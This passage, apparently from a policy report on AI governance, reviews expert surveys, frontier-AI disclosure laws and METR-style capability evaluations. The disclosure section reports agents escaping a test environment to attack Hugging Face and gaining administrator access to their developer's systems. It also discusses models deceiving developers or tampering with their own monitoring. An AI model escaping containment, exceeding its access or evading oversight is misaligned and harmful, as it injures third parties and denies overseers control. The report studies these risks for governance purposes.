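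The wording of the statements probably affected agreement too. Respondents gave a score of 1.6 to pausing development if a company detects "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities, a phrase that lets each reader decide what is sufficient. They gave only 0.6 to not deploying models far more capable than existing ones, a rule that could block a company's next release. Schuett and colleagues suspect that their abstract wording raised agreement overall. They did not ask for reasons, so the survey can't show whether respondents reached the same answer by separate arguments.

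In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked about technical research instead of company practices. Of the 515 researchers they invited, 53 (about 10%) replied. Respondents rated research areas from 1 to 5 for importance and for how much progress an extra $10 million over two years would bring. Each area's score is the product of its two average ratings, with a maximum of 25. Forecasting which abilities will emerge as models grow came first (21.25), followed by testing whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (20.22). Several areas of machine-learning theory came last, the lowest with 4.67.

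These rankings are fragile. The top score is based on three ratings of importance and four of tractability. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people who had published in each area, so many respondents may have been rating their own field. Of the 105 areas on the list, 29 received too few ratings to rank, so an area's absence from the ranking is not evidence of how important it is. The unranked areas include tests of whether AI can automate AI research, as the fast-takeover account requires, and ways to prevent AI from causing the concentration of power that Narayanan and Kapoor fear.

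The experts surveyed agreed most about evaluation and monitoring, and least about building safeguards. The variance of their ratings was 0.29 for detecting hidden capabilities but 2.80 for designing AI whose safety can be verified.

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing robustness directly. It asked 76 experts whether each of 27 measures would reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, weapons of mass destruction, and discrimination. Depending on the risk, 70–91% agreed that reporting safety incidents and sharing security information would help, 70–86% said the same of risk assessments before deployment, and 62–87% of outside audits. Support was lower, at 51–78%, for limits set by a third party that would immediately halt development or deployment when crossed.

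That is good evidence that experts expect some measures to work against several kinds of harm. But none of the four risks was loss of control, and the survey assumed that the law would require each measure, companies would carry it out well and competent regulators would oversee it. Those conditions are much less likely in a race between companies or states. The survey therefore tests whether measures work against different kinds of harm, but leaves out most of what distinguishes threat models from each other.

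The largest recent exercise is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and revise their own. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for three rounds in late 2025. Of the 826 people whose invitations they could track, 20% took part, and 79% of the full panel completed all three rounds. The panel rated 24 risks from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks tied for first at 3.49, and concentration of power followed at 3.47.

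After three rounds, the experts still disagreed about which threats were most concerning. When each chose three top concerns, no risk appeared on more than 27% of the lists. They also disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe was, especially for risks without historical precedent, such as misalignment and the concentration of power.

The experts did expect precautions to help. On average, they put the chance that dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years at 21.5% if nothing changed and 12% with "pragmatic" precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. But the questionnaire didn't specify the precautions, so each expert could imagine a different set. Saeri and colleagues also didn't ask which measures would work. Their results strengthen the case for looking for robust measures but don't identify any.

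A survey that asked experts what the risks are and how best to address each one might find much less agreement than Schuett and colleagues did. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes putting these questions to American and Chinese experts. It predicts many contradictory answers and no clear majority, but also that views will converge as the risks become more apparent.

### Statements written to be signed

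A public statement needs wording that everyone is willing to sign. The best-known statement on AI risk, published by the Center for AI Safety in May 2023, is a single sentence that calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It proposes no measure and describes no route to extinction. Its signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI.

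The 2025 statement on superintelligence called for a halt to development until there was broad public consent and a scientific consensus that people could build it safely and keep it under control. The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* lists Hinton, Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and former US national security adviser Susan Rice among those who signed. Many people could agree that the danger was serious, but the three company heads, who would have had to stop work, were not among the signatories when the statement came out.

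The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) is a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The group met five times between October 2023 and 2026, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Its first statement, reproduced in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, is worded so that people with almost any threat model could find their own concern in it. The statement warns about terrorists using AI and about systems escaping human control, and adds that even aligned AI could "destabilize or disempower existing institutions".

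Later statements were more specific but still left room for interpretation. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from the 2024 meeting in Beijing, includes a rule that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. A company that tells its agents to help build its next model could argue that it has given that approval. Another rule forbids AI from taking actions to "unduly" increase its power but does not define "unduly".

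At a separate workshop on red lines, participants raised seven areas of concern, including loss of control and autonomous weapons. But The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) warns that the specific red lines it lists "do not represent full consensus".

The Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for technical safety research, is more detailed because its subject is narrower. More than 100 experts from 11 countries contributed to the first version in 2025, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article on the website of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. Contributors to the second version came from 13 countries and included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026), the organisers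 built a draft from existing work, including the International AI Safety Report, and revised it over several rounds of comments until it expressed points of broad agreement. They excluded research on AI policy.

The organisers also looked for "areas of mutual interest", where competitors lose little by sharing what they know. Boeing and Airbus, for example, share safety information while competing to sell aircraft. This is a sensible basis for cooperation, but it favours work that requires little sacrifice from participants. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. Agreement on research priorities does not provide those incentives.

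### How much an endorsement is worth

Who takes part can determine what a group agrees on. Before a public event at Harvard about the risk of extinction from AI, the audience's median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment was about 50%. The median was 5% in a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers a similar question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes much of the gap to who chose to attend, although the wording also differed slightly and AI had advanced in the meantime. Expert panels are also self-selected, since someone who considers catastrophic risk absurd has little reason to spend an hour rating ways to prevent it.

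Counting endorsements can also exaggerate how much evidence there is. Suppose a government starts out thinking that a measure is equally likely to help or harm, and that any expert judges such questions correctly 70% of the time. One endorsement raises the chance that the measure helps to 70%. Two endorsements reached independently raise it to

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 84%.

If the second expert only repeats the first one's argument, the chance stays at 70%, and a hundred more signatures based on that argument would not change it.

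The same people often appear in several of these exercises. Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell helped start IDAIS, sat on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus and signed the superintelligence statement. Russell also answered Schuett and colleagues' survey. The profiles in *International Dialogues on AI Safety* show that Andrew Yao, another founder of IDAIS, signed each of its first three statements. Their repeated support is closer to one piece of evidence than to four, though they may well be right.

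An endorsement is stronger evidence when it goes against the signers' own interests, as when more than 1,100 AI company employees signed a July 2026 letter asking for ways to slow their industry. Agreement on goals that few people would reject is weaker evidence. For example, *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) argues that humanity needs a way of living with AI in which people keep meaningful control over their lives, and enough stability between rival powers to build it. People who accept both goals would still disagree about which policies serve them.

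Outside audits have some of the best support by these standards. Opponents endorsed them in the joint essay, company employees and academics endorsed them in 2023, and most experts in the 2024 survey expected them to reduce each of four risks. A plausible reason for this agreement is that people who disagree about the danger can all use better information about it. But that explains only their support for gathering facts. A company and a regulator could both welcome an audit and then disagree about whether its results justify stopping a release.

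Experts' priorities also don't necessarily match those of the governments that would have to act. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* describes consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions before an international meeting on AI. Most groups ranked safety first, but governments were the only group to put building their own countries' AI capacity first.

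## Requiring AI developers to disclose what they build and how they test it

Disclosure laws are meant to give people outside AI companies the facts they would need to respond to any of the three threats. These laws can require developers to report what a model can do, how they tested it, what safeguards surround it and what accidents it has caused. Both sides of the joint essay in Asterisk wanted the public to learn quickly about capabilities, safety techniques and incidents.

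Disclosure prevents harm only if four steps succeed: someone inside the company notices a problem, the company reports it in time, someone independent checks the report, and someone with enough power acts on it. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, a dangerous fact would lead to a response only 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of the time.

### The laws in late 2026

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) was the first American law of this kind. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most duties fall on "large" developers, meaning frontier model developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

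A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework explains how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. When it releases a model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets.

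New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Late amendments adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The final Act also dropped outside audits and whistleblower protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Companies must report incidents within 72 hours, which is stricter than California's requirement. The Act also lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services write further rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law.

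The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers smaller models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, so a model trained with as much compute as GPT-4 would fall under the European law but not the Californian one. Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A Code of Practice published in July 2025 gives the details. Signing is voluntary, but following the code is one way for a company to show that it complies with the Act.

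| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Main documents | Public framework and release reports; confidential summaries on internal use | Public safety plans and release reports | Safety framework and model reports for the EU's AI Office |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
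| Whistleblower protection | For employees who handle critical safety risks | None in the Act | Under the EU's general whistleblower directive |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The fines differ more than the duties do. A company with €20 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to €600 million under the European rules. California's maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to it.

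Congress could still override the state laws. SB 53 does not apply wherever federal law overrides it. It also lets a company report incidents under a federal rule instead, if the state has approved that rule as at least equally strict. The law firm Davis Polk describes a similar option in New York. In late 2026 the states were still applying their own laws, and the White House had settled for voluntary promises. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI and other developers agreed to more internal oversight and independent auditing under a non-binding framework.

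### What happened after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to court filings described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. They gained access to five customer datasets.

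OpenAI says it didn't learn of the attack until Hugging Face told it days later. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company had ignored or missed signs of escaped agents for weeks. SB 53's 15-day deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so it doesn't help with incidents the developer has failed to notice.

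SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack, even after the company knew about it. The state said the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first two are tampering with or stealing a model's weights, and losing control of a model, but each counts only if someone is hurt or killed. The third is catastrophic harm, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Most near misses therefore go unreported, although they could warn of harm while there is still time to prevent it.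 The European code is better on this point because it gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, whether or not anyone is hurt.

OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily. Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes within days, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. But the state says in its complaint that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing and had made only 27 of those incidents public. These figures are a rare measure of how much a leading developer discloses voluntarily, though they come from one side of a lawsuit, and the two counts may define an incident differently. OpenAI had also notified 100 outside organisations about misbehaviour by its models, so some of those affected knew more than the public did.

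The state had trouble checking what OpenAI told it. It alleges that the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. SB 53 would not have solved this problem, because it requires large developers to explain how they use outside assessors but does not require an audit.

Employees can sometimes reveal what their company withholds. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also set up an internal channel for anonymous reports and give each person who uses it monthly updates. If an employee sues over a dismissal, for example, and shows that a report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed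 the employee anyway.

These protections are strong but cover only the few employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. That leaves out many engineers who might see a problem first. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing the group. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking, but a dangerous project may not break any law.

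SB 53's protection also depends on whom an employee tells. It covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but does not mention journalists or outside evaluators. Duball reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in autumn 2026 for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of them had been the company's contact for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations reviewing the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said the employees had mishandled sensitive information. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they give people in such jobs a reason to tell auditors less.

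California sued OpenAI in November 2026, but the title page of its complaint cites laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The state is asking for court orders to end the alleged practices and $2,500 for each proven violation of the unfair-competition law by each defendant. It argues in part that OpenAI misled the public by promising close monitoring and secure test environments. These public promises had some use even though SB 53's reporting rule did not apply, because the state could compare them with the company's conduct.

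### Models that stay inside the company

In a fast takeover, the dangerous model may never be released to customers, because a company can gain more by using it to build the next model than by selling it. SB 53 requires a public report only when a developer "deploys" a model, meaning it makes the model available to someone else. Until then, outsiders depend on the confidential summaries sent to the Office of Emergency Services. This gap already matters, because California alleges that OpenAI is developing models drastically more advanced than anything on the market.

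Those summaries might also arrive too late. In the *AI 2027* scenario, automated research eventually runs about fifty times as fast as human research. At that speed, a company would make five months' worth of algorithmic progress within New York's 72-hour deadline, two years' worth within California's 15-day deadline, and more than twelve years' worth between quarterly summaries, unless it ran out of improvements first. No company is close to that speed today, so the deadlines are more useful now than they would be in that scenario.

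The revenue threshold leaves another gap. A well-funded company that used its model only internally might sell too little to count as a large developer. It would still have to report critical incidents but would not have to publish a safety framework or send summaries about internal use. SB 53's fines apply only to large developers, so the state could not fine such a company under the law even for concealing an incident.

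The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports and may pass them to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but SB 53 gives it no power to stop a company from training or using a model, even after an alarming report. Legislators could respond to a slower crisis, but in a takeover lasting weeks, disclosure would help only if another authority already had the power to intervene and was ready to use it.

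OpenAI has asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. Constantin reports that the company wants the law to cover conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That would cover the Hugging Face attack, but not obviously another attack described in the state's complaint, in which experimental agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI itself. The second attack is more alarming to someone who fears a fast takeover, because a model that controls its developer's systems could interfere with its own monitoring or the training of its successor. OpenAI also asked for stronger protection of internal systems, but that would not by itself require a company to tell the state when the protection fails.

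A more direct approach is to place outside safety auditors inside AI companies. A California bill called the Assure Act would do this, and would extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also calls for auditors with extensive internal access, partly to check how companies divide their compute. An auditor on site could notice a problem between quarterly summaries. But the auditor would need a way to raise the alarm without the company's permission, and access to the strongest internal models, because audits designed around released products would miss the main danger.

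### Facts about dependence

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of large-scale harm from "a single incident", which excludes most of what worries people who expect a gradual loss of control. A country could lose control by handing thousands of ordinary decisions to AI, with each handover legal and harmless on its own and no incident to report.

Another problem is that a safety report lists a model's intended uses, while the gradual account depends on how people actually use it. Useful facts would include how many welfare claims or loans AI decides without human review, whether staff could take over if the system failed, and how much of a government's work relies on one supplier. Developers could estimate some of this from their usage records, but banks, employers and ministries hold the rest, and using AI does not in itself bring them under SB 53. OpenAI's published estimate of how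 many research tasks its agents complete is closer to what is needed, but it covers only one company and was published voluntarily.

Christiano's worry about police forces that reduce reported crime instead of crime applies to better statistics too. If a law required a bank to publish the share of loans that a person had reviewed, the bank could raise that share by having an employee approve hundreds of AI decisions an hour. Auditors would need to find out whether reviewers ever overruled the system, and whether they had the time and knowledge to do so.

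People with accurate figures would still have to work out how to respond. A ministry that learned it depended too heavily on AI could rehire people, but a company that rehired people might lose business to competitors. Disclosure could help voters and unions recognise the trend early enough to demand rules that apply to everyone. Current laws on frontier AI do little to help with this, though they probably do no harm.

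### Rivals and borders

In a multipolar world, the least regulated developer may matter most. Pozza and colleagues explain that the RAISE Act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York. The state can fine a company with offices and customers there, but it has little power over a foreign laboratory that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. In Critch's Production Web story, disclosure rules fail in a similar way, because business moves to countries that require less disclosure.

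A company that admits its accidents may lose customers to rivals that hide theirs. A law that requires competitors to report too can reduce that risk. It also lets customers compare the companies, and each company can learn from the others' failures. The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta soon after OpenAI's suggest that one company's admission can encourage others, but they don't show that companies would keep admitting failures after public attention moved on.

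Disclosure could also intensify a race. A company that learns its rival is only a month ahead may cut its safety tests to catch up, while a company that falsely believes it is far ahead may take its time. In *AI 2027*, the committee knows that a Chinese competitor is two months behind and keeps using a misaligned model. Disclosure would fail the no-regret test in such a case, because people would have been safer if the competitors had known less about each other.

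The effect of disclosure depends on what companies reveal. Competitors can learn how to avoid harm from news of an accident or a new safeguard, but they can also use details of a training method to speed up their own development. Test results are harder to classify, because evidence that a model is dangerous is also evidence that it is capable. Giving governments the detailed results and the public a summary would reduce this problem within one country, but rival governments would still have reason to spy on each other.

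Lifland and colleagues propose requiring companies to set aside part of their compute for safety research and publish nearly all the code and results that compute produces. Competition would deter companies from secretly using it to make their models more capable, because they would be giving the improvements to their rivals. The rule would work best between companies under the same government. Across borders, it could give useful research to a country that published nothing in return.

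None of these rules would do much about a flash war. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes the lawful activity of the federal government, and armed forces have strong reasons to keep their systems secret. Two governments might still tell each other privately which decisions they had not given to AI, but they would have to arrange that through diplomacy.

### Paperwork, secrets and cost

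The Hugging Face case partly supports critics' complaint that disclosure laws produce documents instead of safety. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) replies that mandatory transparency is the right place to start when a technology changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, similarly argues that governments should first collect better evidence, because they may lock in bad rules if they act too early and may act too late if they wait. The report also accepts that California needs fuller information about serious incidents and a response to recursive self-improvement.

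Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined for breaking its own published framework. This gives the company's promises some legal force, but it also gives companies a reason to keep them vague. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Minimum standards would prevent this, but legislators would have to decide which safety practices work, and the argument for starting with transparency is that they do not yet know which ones do.

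Companies also fear that disclosure will expose trade secrets or help attackers. SB 53 lets them remove sensitive details from published documents if they explain why and keep the full version for five years. Incident reports and summaries about internal use are exempt from the state's public-records law. Beginning in January 2027, the public will get a yearly report on incidents that omits companies' names. These safeguards answer much of the objection, but they make the public depend on a few officials to recognise a warning, because independent researchers cannot check the withheld material.

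The cost to small firms is a weaker objection to these laws, since few companies can afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations and the heaviest duties apply only above $500 million in revenue. New York also exempts academic research at its accredited universities. But a threshold high enough to exempt small firms may eventually exempt dangerous models too. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller developers might one day pose catastrophic risks, and they told the state's Department of Technology to recommend any needed changes to the definitions every year from 2027. If training becomes much cheaper, the state may have to choose between regulating many more companies and leaving some dangerous models unregulated.

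## Testing models for dangerous abilities as early warning

Disclosure laws can only make developers report what they have noticed. Developers look for dangerous abilities mainly through capability evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. European law already requires evaluations of the largest models, but whether a result serves as a warning depends on which tasks the testers choose, where they set the threshold for concern, and what people do when a model crosses it.

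### From a test to a warning

Testers first choose an ability that would matter in a catastrophe, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks or automating AI research. A fast takeover depends most on the last ability, which Anthropic covers in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks.

Next, testers build tasks that represent the ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, mostly uses self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score. It pays skilled professionals to do most of the same tasks and records how long they take. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) turned these times into a scale. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time.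 The length indicates how hard the task is, not how long the AI works on it. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The testers then have to draw out the model's best performance. A model can fail because its tools break or its budget runs out, and testers who mistake this for inability will warn too late. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how its staff try to avoid this. They adjust the model's tools on a small practice set, then run the model six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all. They check the runs for cheating, fit a curve relating success to task length, and find the length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

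The threshold for a warning should lie below the point of danger. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy sets one for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company reaches it when two conditions hold:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capability progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research.
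- The automation of research is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

A doubling is far below the fiftyfold acceleration of algorithmic research in *AI 2027*, so it could in principle leave time to act.

The last step is to decide in advance what will happen when a model crosses the threshold, because otherwise the test result only starts an argument about how to respond. A company might tighten its security, call in outside reviewers, withhold the model or stop training.

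### How much time a warning gives

Suppose the length of task that models can complete doubles every T months, and the ability becomes dangerous at k times the warning level. The time between warning and danger is then

lead = T × log₂(k).

If k is 16, models need four doublings to get from the warning level to the dangerous one. That takes 16 months if T is 4, but only 4 months if T is 1.

Delays in detection and response use up some of that time. If developers test every three months, a model could cross the threshold just after one test and go unnoticed until the next. If a government then needs six months to respond, the total delay is nine months. The response would arrive seven months before the danger when T is 4, but five months after it when T is 1.

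Lowering the threshold works badly when progress is fast. To cover a delay of nine months, k must be at least 2^(9/T), which is about 5 when T is 4 and 512 when T is 1. If danger begins with tasks that take a person a month, or about 170 working hours, the warning level would be about 36 hours in the slower case and 20 minutes in the faster one. GPT-5 had passed 20 minutes by August 2025, so an alarm set there would have been sounding for well over a year, and people would probably have begun to ignore it.

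The formula also assumes that T stays the same between the warning level and the dangerous one. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, four doublings take 7.5 months instead of 16. If a new model jumps from below the warning level to above the dangerous one, the warning gives no lead time. Its value therefore depends mostly on whether progress is continuous, which Google DeepMind explicitly assumes in its safety plan. People who expect a fast takeover have the most reason to doubt this assumption, because they expect AI to speed up the research that determines T.

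Equal multiples of task length may not be equal increases in difficulty for an AI, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of task length. But if difficulty also levels off somewhere among tasks that take weeks, models could become able to do much longer tasks with little warning.

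### Time horizons in 2025 and 2026

METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's early 2026 update, puts the newer pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. With k at 16, which is four doublings, the lead falls from 28 months to about 14.

Even people who study these trends closely have underestimated them. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40. In February METR estimated that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already reached about 12 hours, as Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The Information reported that by November the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, as cited in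 Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. A working week is roughly the top of Cotra's range.

The individual figures are much less certain than the trend. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a twelvefold difference. If danger lay at 16 times the warning level, such an imprecise measurement could hardly distinguish a model that had just reached the warning level from one that was nearly dangerous. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% however the analysis treated uncertainty in the human completion times. But a systematic error in those times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If true horizons were 2.3 times the measured ones, the warning would come more than four months late at the current pace.

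METR's older tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) therefore added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who expects AI to develop as a normal technology, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

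If AI models have weak judgement, that is some reassurance that they couldn't run a research programme alone. It is less reassuring about whether they could speed research up, because people can supply the judgement while AI does most of the other work.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure this from inside a company. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The score grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it did between March 2024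 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

The estimate depends on how METR analyses the data. Other choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gives 1.4, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. But readers cannot check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, saying it could help other developers move faster.

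Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see one sudden jump and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased internal models are included. Outsiders who test models after release could therefore miss the warning that matters most for a fast takeover.

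METR's estimate falls almost exactly on Anthropic's threshold, and people disagree about whether the company has crossed it. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, in a version it kept private, the company said the true figure was plausibly above two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic has since told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra thinks it has already met.

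More data may not settle such a dispute in time, so a policy needs a rule for doubtful cases. If Anthropic counted a threshold as crossed once the confidence interval included it, METR's result would be enough. If it waited until the whole interval was above the threshold of two, the real acceleration might be close to three before anyone responded.

Cotra also argues that doubling overall progress requires a much larger increase in researchers' output. Suppose better algorithms and more training compute normally contribute equally to progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate. Algorithmic progress must then triple for the total to double, because ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2. Cotra allows for a two- to threefold increase. Research on algorithms also needs compute for experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the speed of research rises with the square root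 of labour, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. New ideas also get harder to find, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

The figure of ten is only as reliable as that simple model. But if it is roughly right, a company at the threshold is much closer to automating its research than it would seem from the figure of two. Crossing this threshold also affects the others, because if capability progress runs twice as fast, T halves, and so does the lead from every warning about cyberattacks or biological weapons.

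OpenAI's data are less dramatic. Its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours and 35% of those lasting four to eight hours, the latter up from 13% in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. So models that can finish week-long tasks in METR's tests still fail more than half the time on ordinary tasks of a few hours at OpenAI.

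Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI observes in its own work. At one doubling every 3.6 months, horizons would take about a year and a half to grow 33-fold. METR's tasks are cleaner than real work, and METR says that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of a computer scoring it. Company data are probably the better guide to when AI will automate research, but they come from the company itself, whose staff choose which tasks to give the agents. The data also show success rates at least doubling within seven months.

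An experiment can avoid some of these problems. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to use either Opus 4.6 or a newer model, Fable 5, while they made a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of work to match what the others achieved in eight. The pilot covered only one task, but it didn't rely on people's guesses about how much AI had helped them. Such guesses had already caused problems in a survey that Anthropic used as evidence of low risk. METR (2026) criticised the survey in May because the sample was small and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that conclusion on other evidence.

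### When models recognise a test

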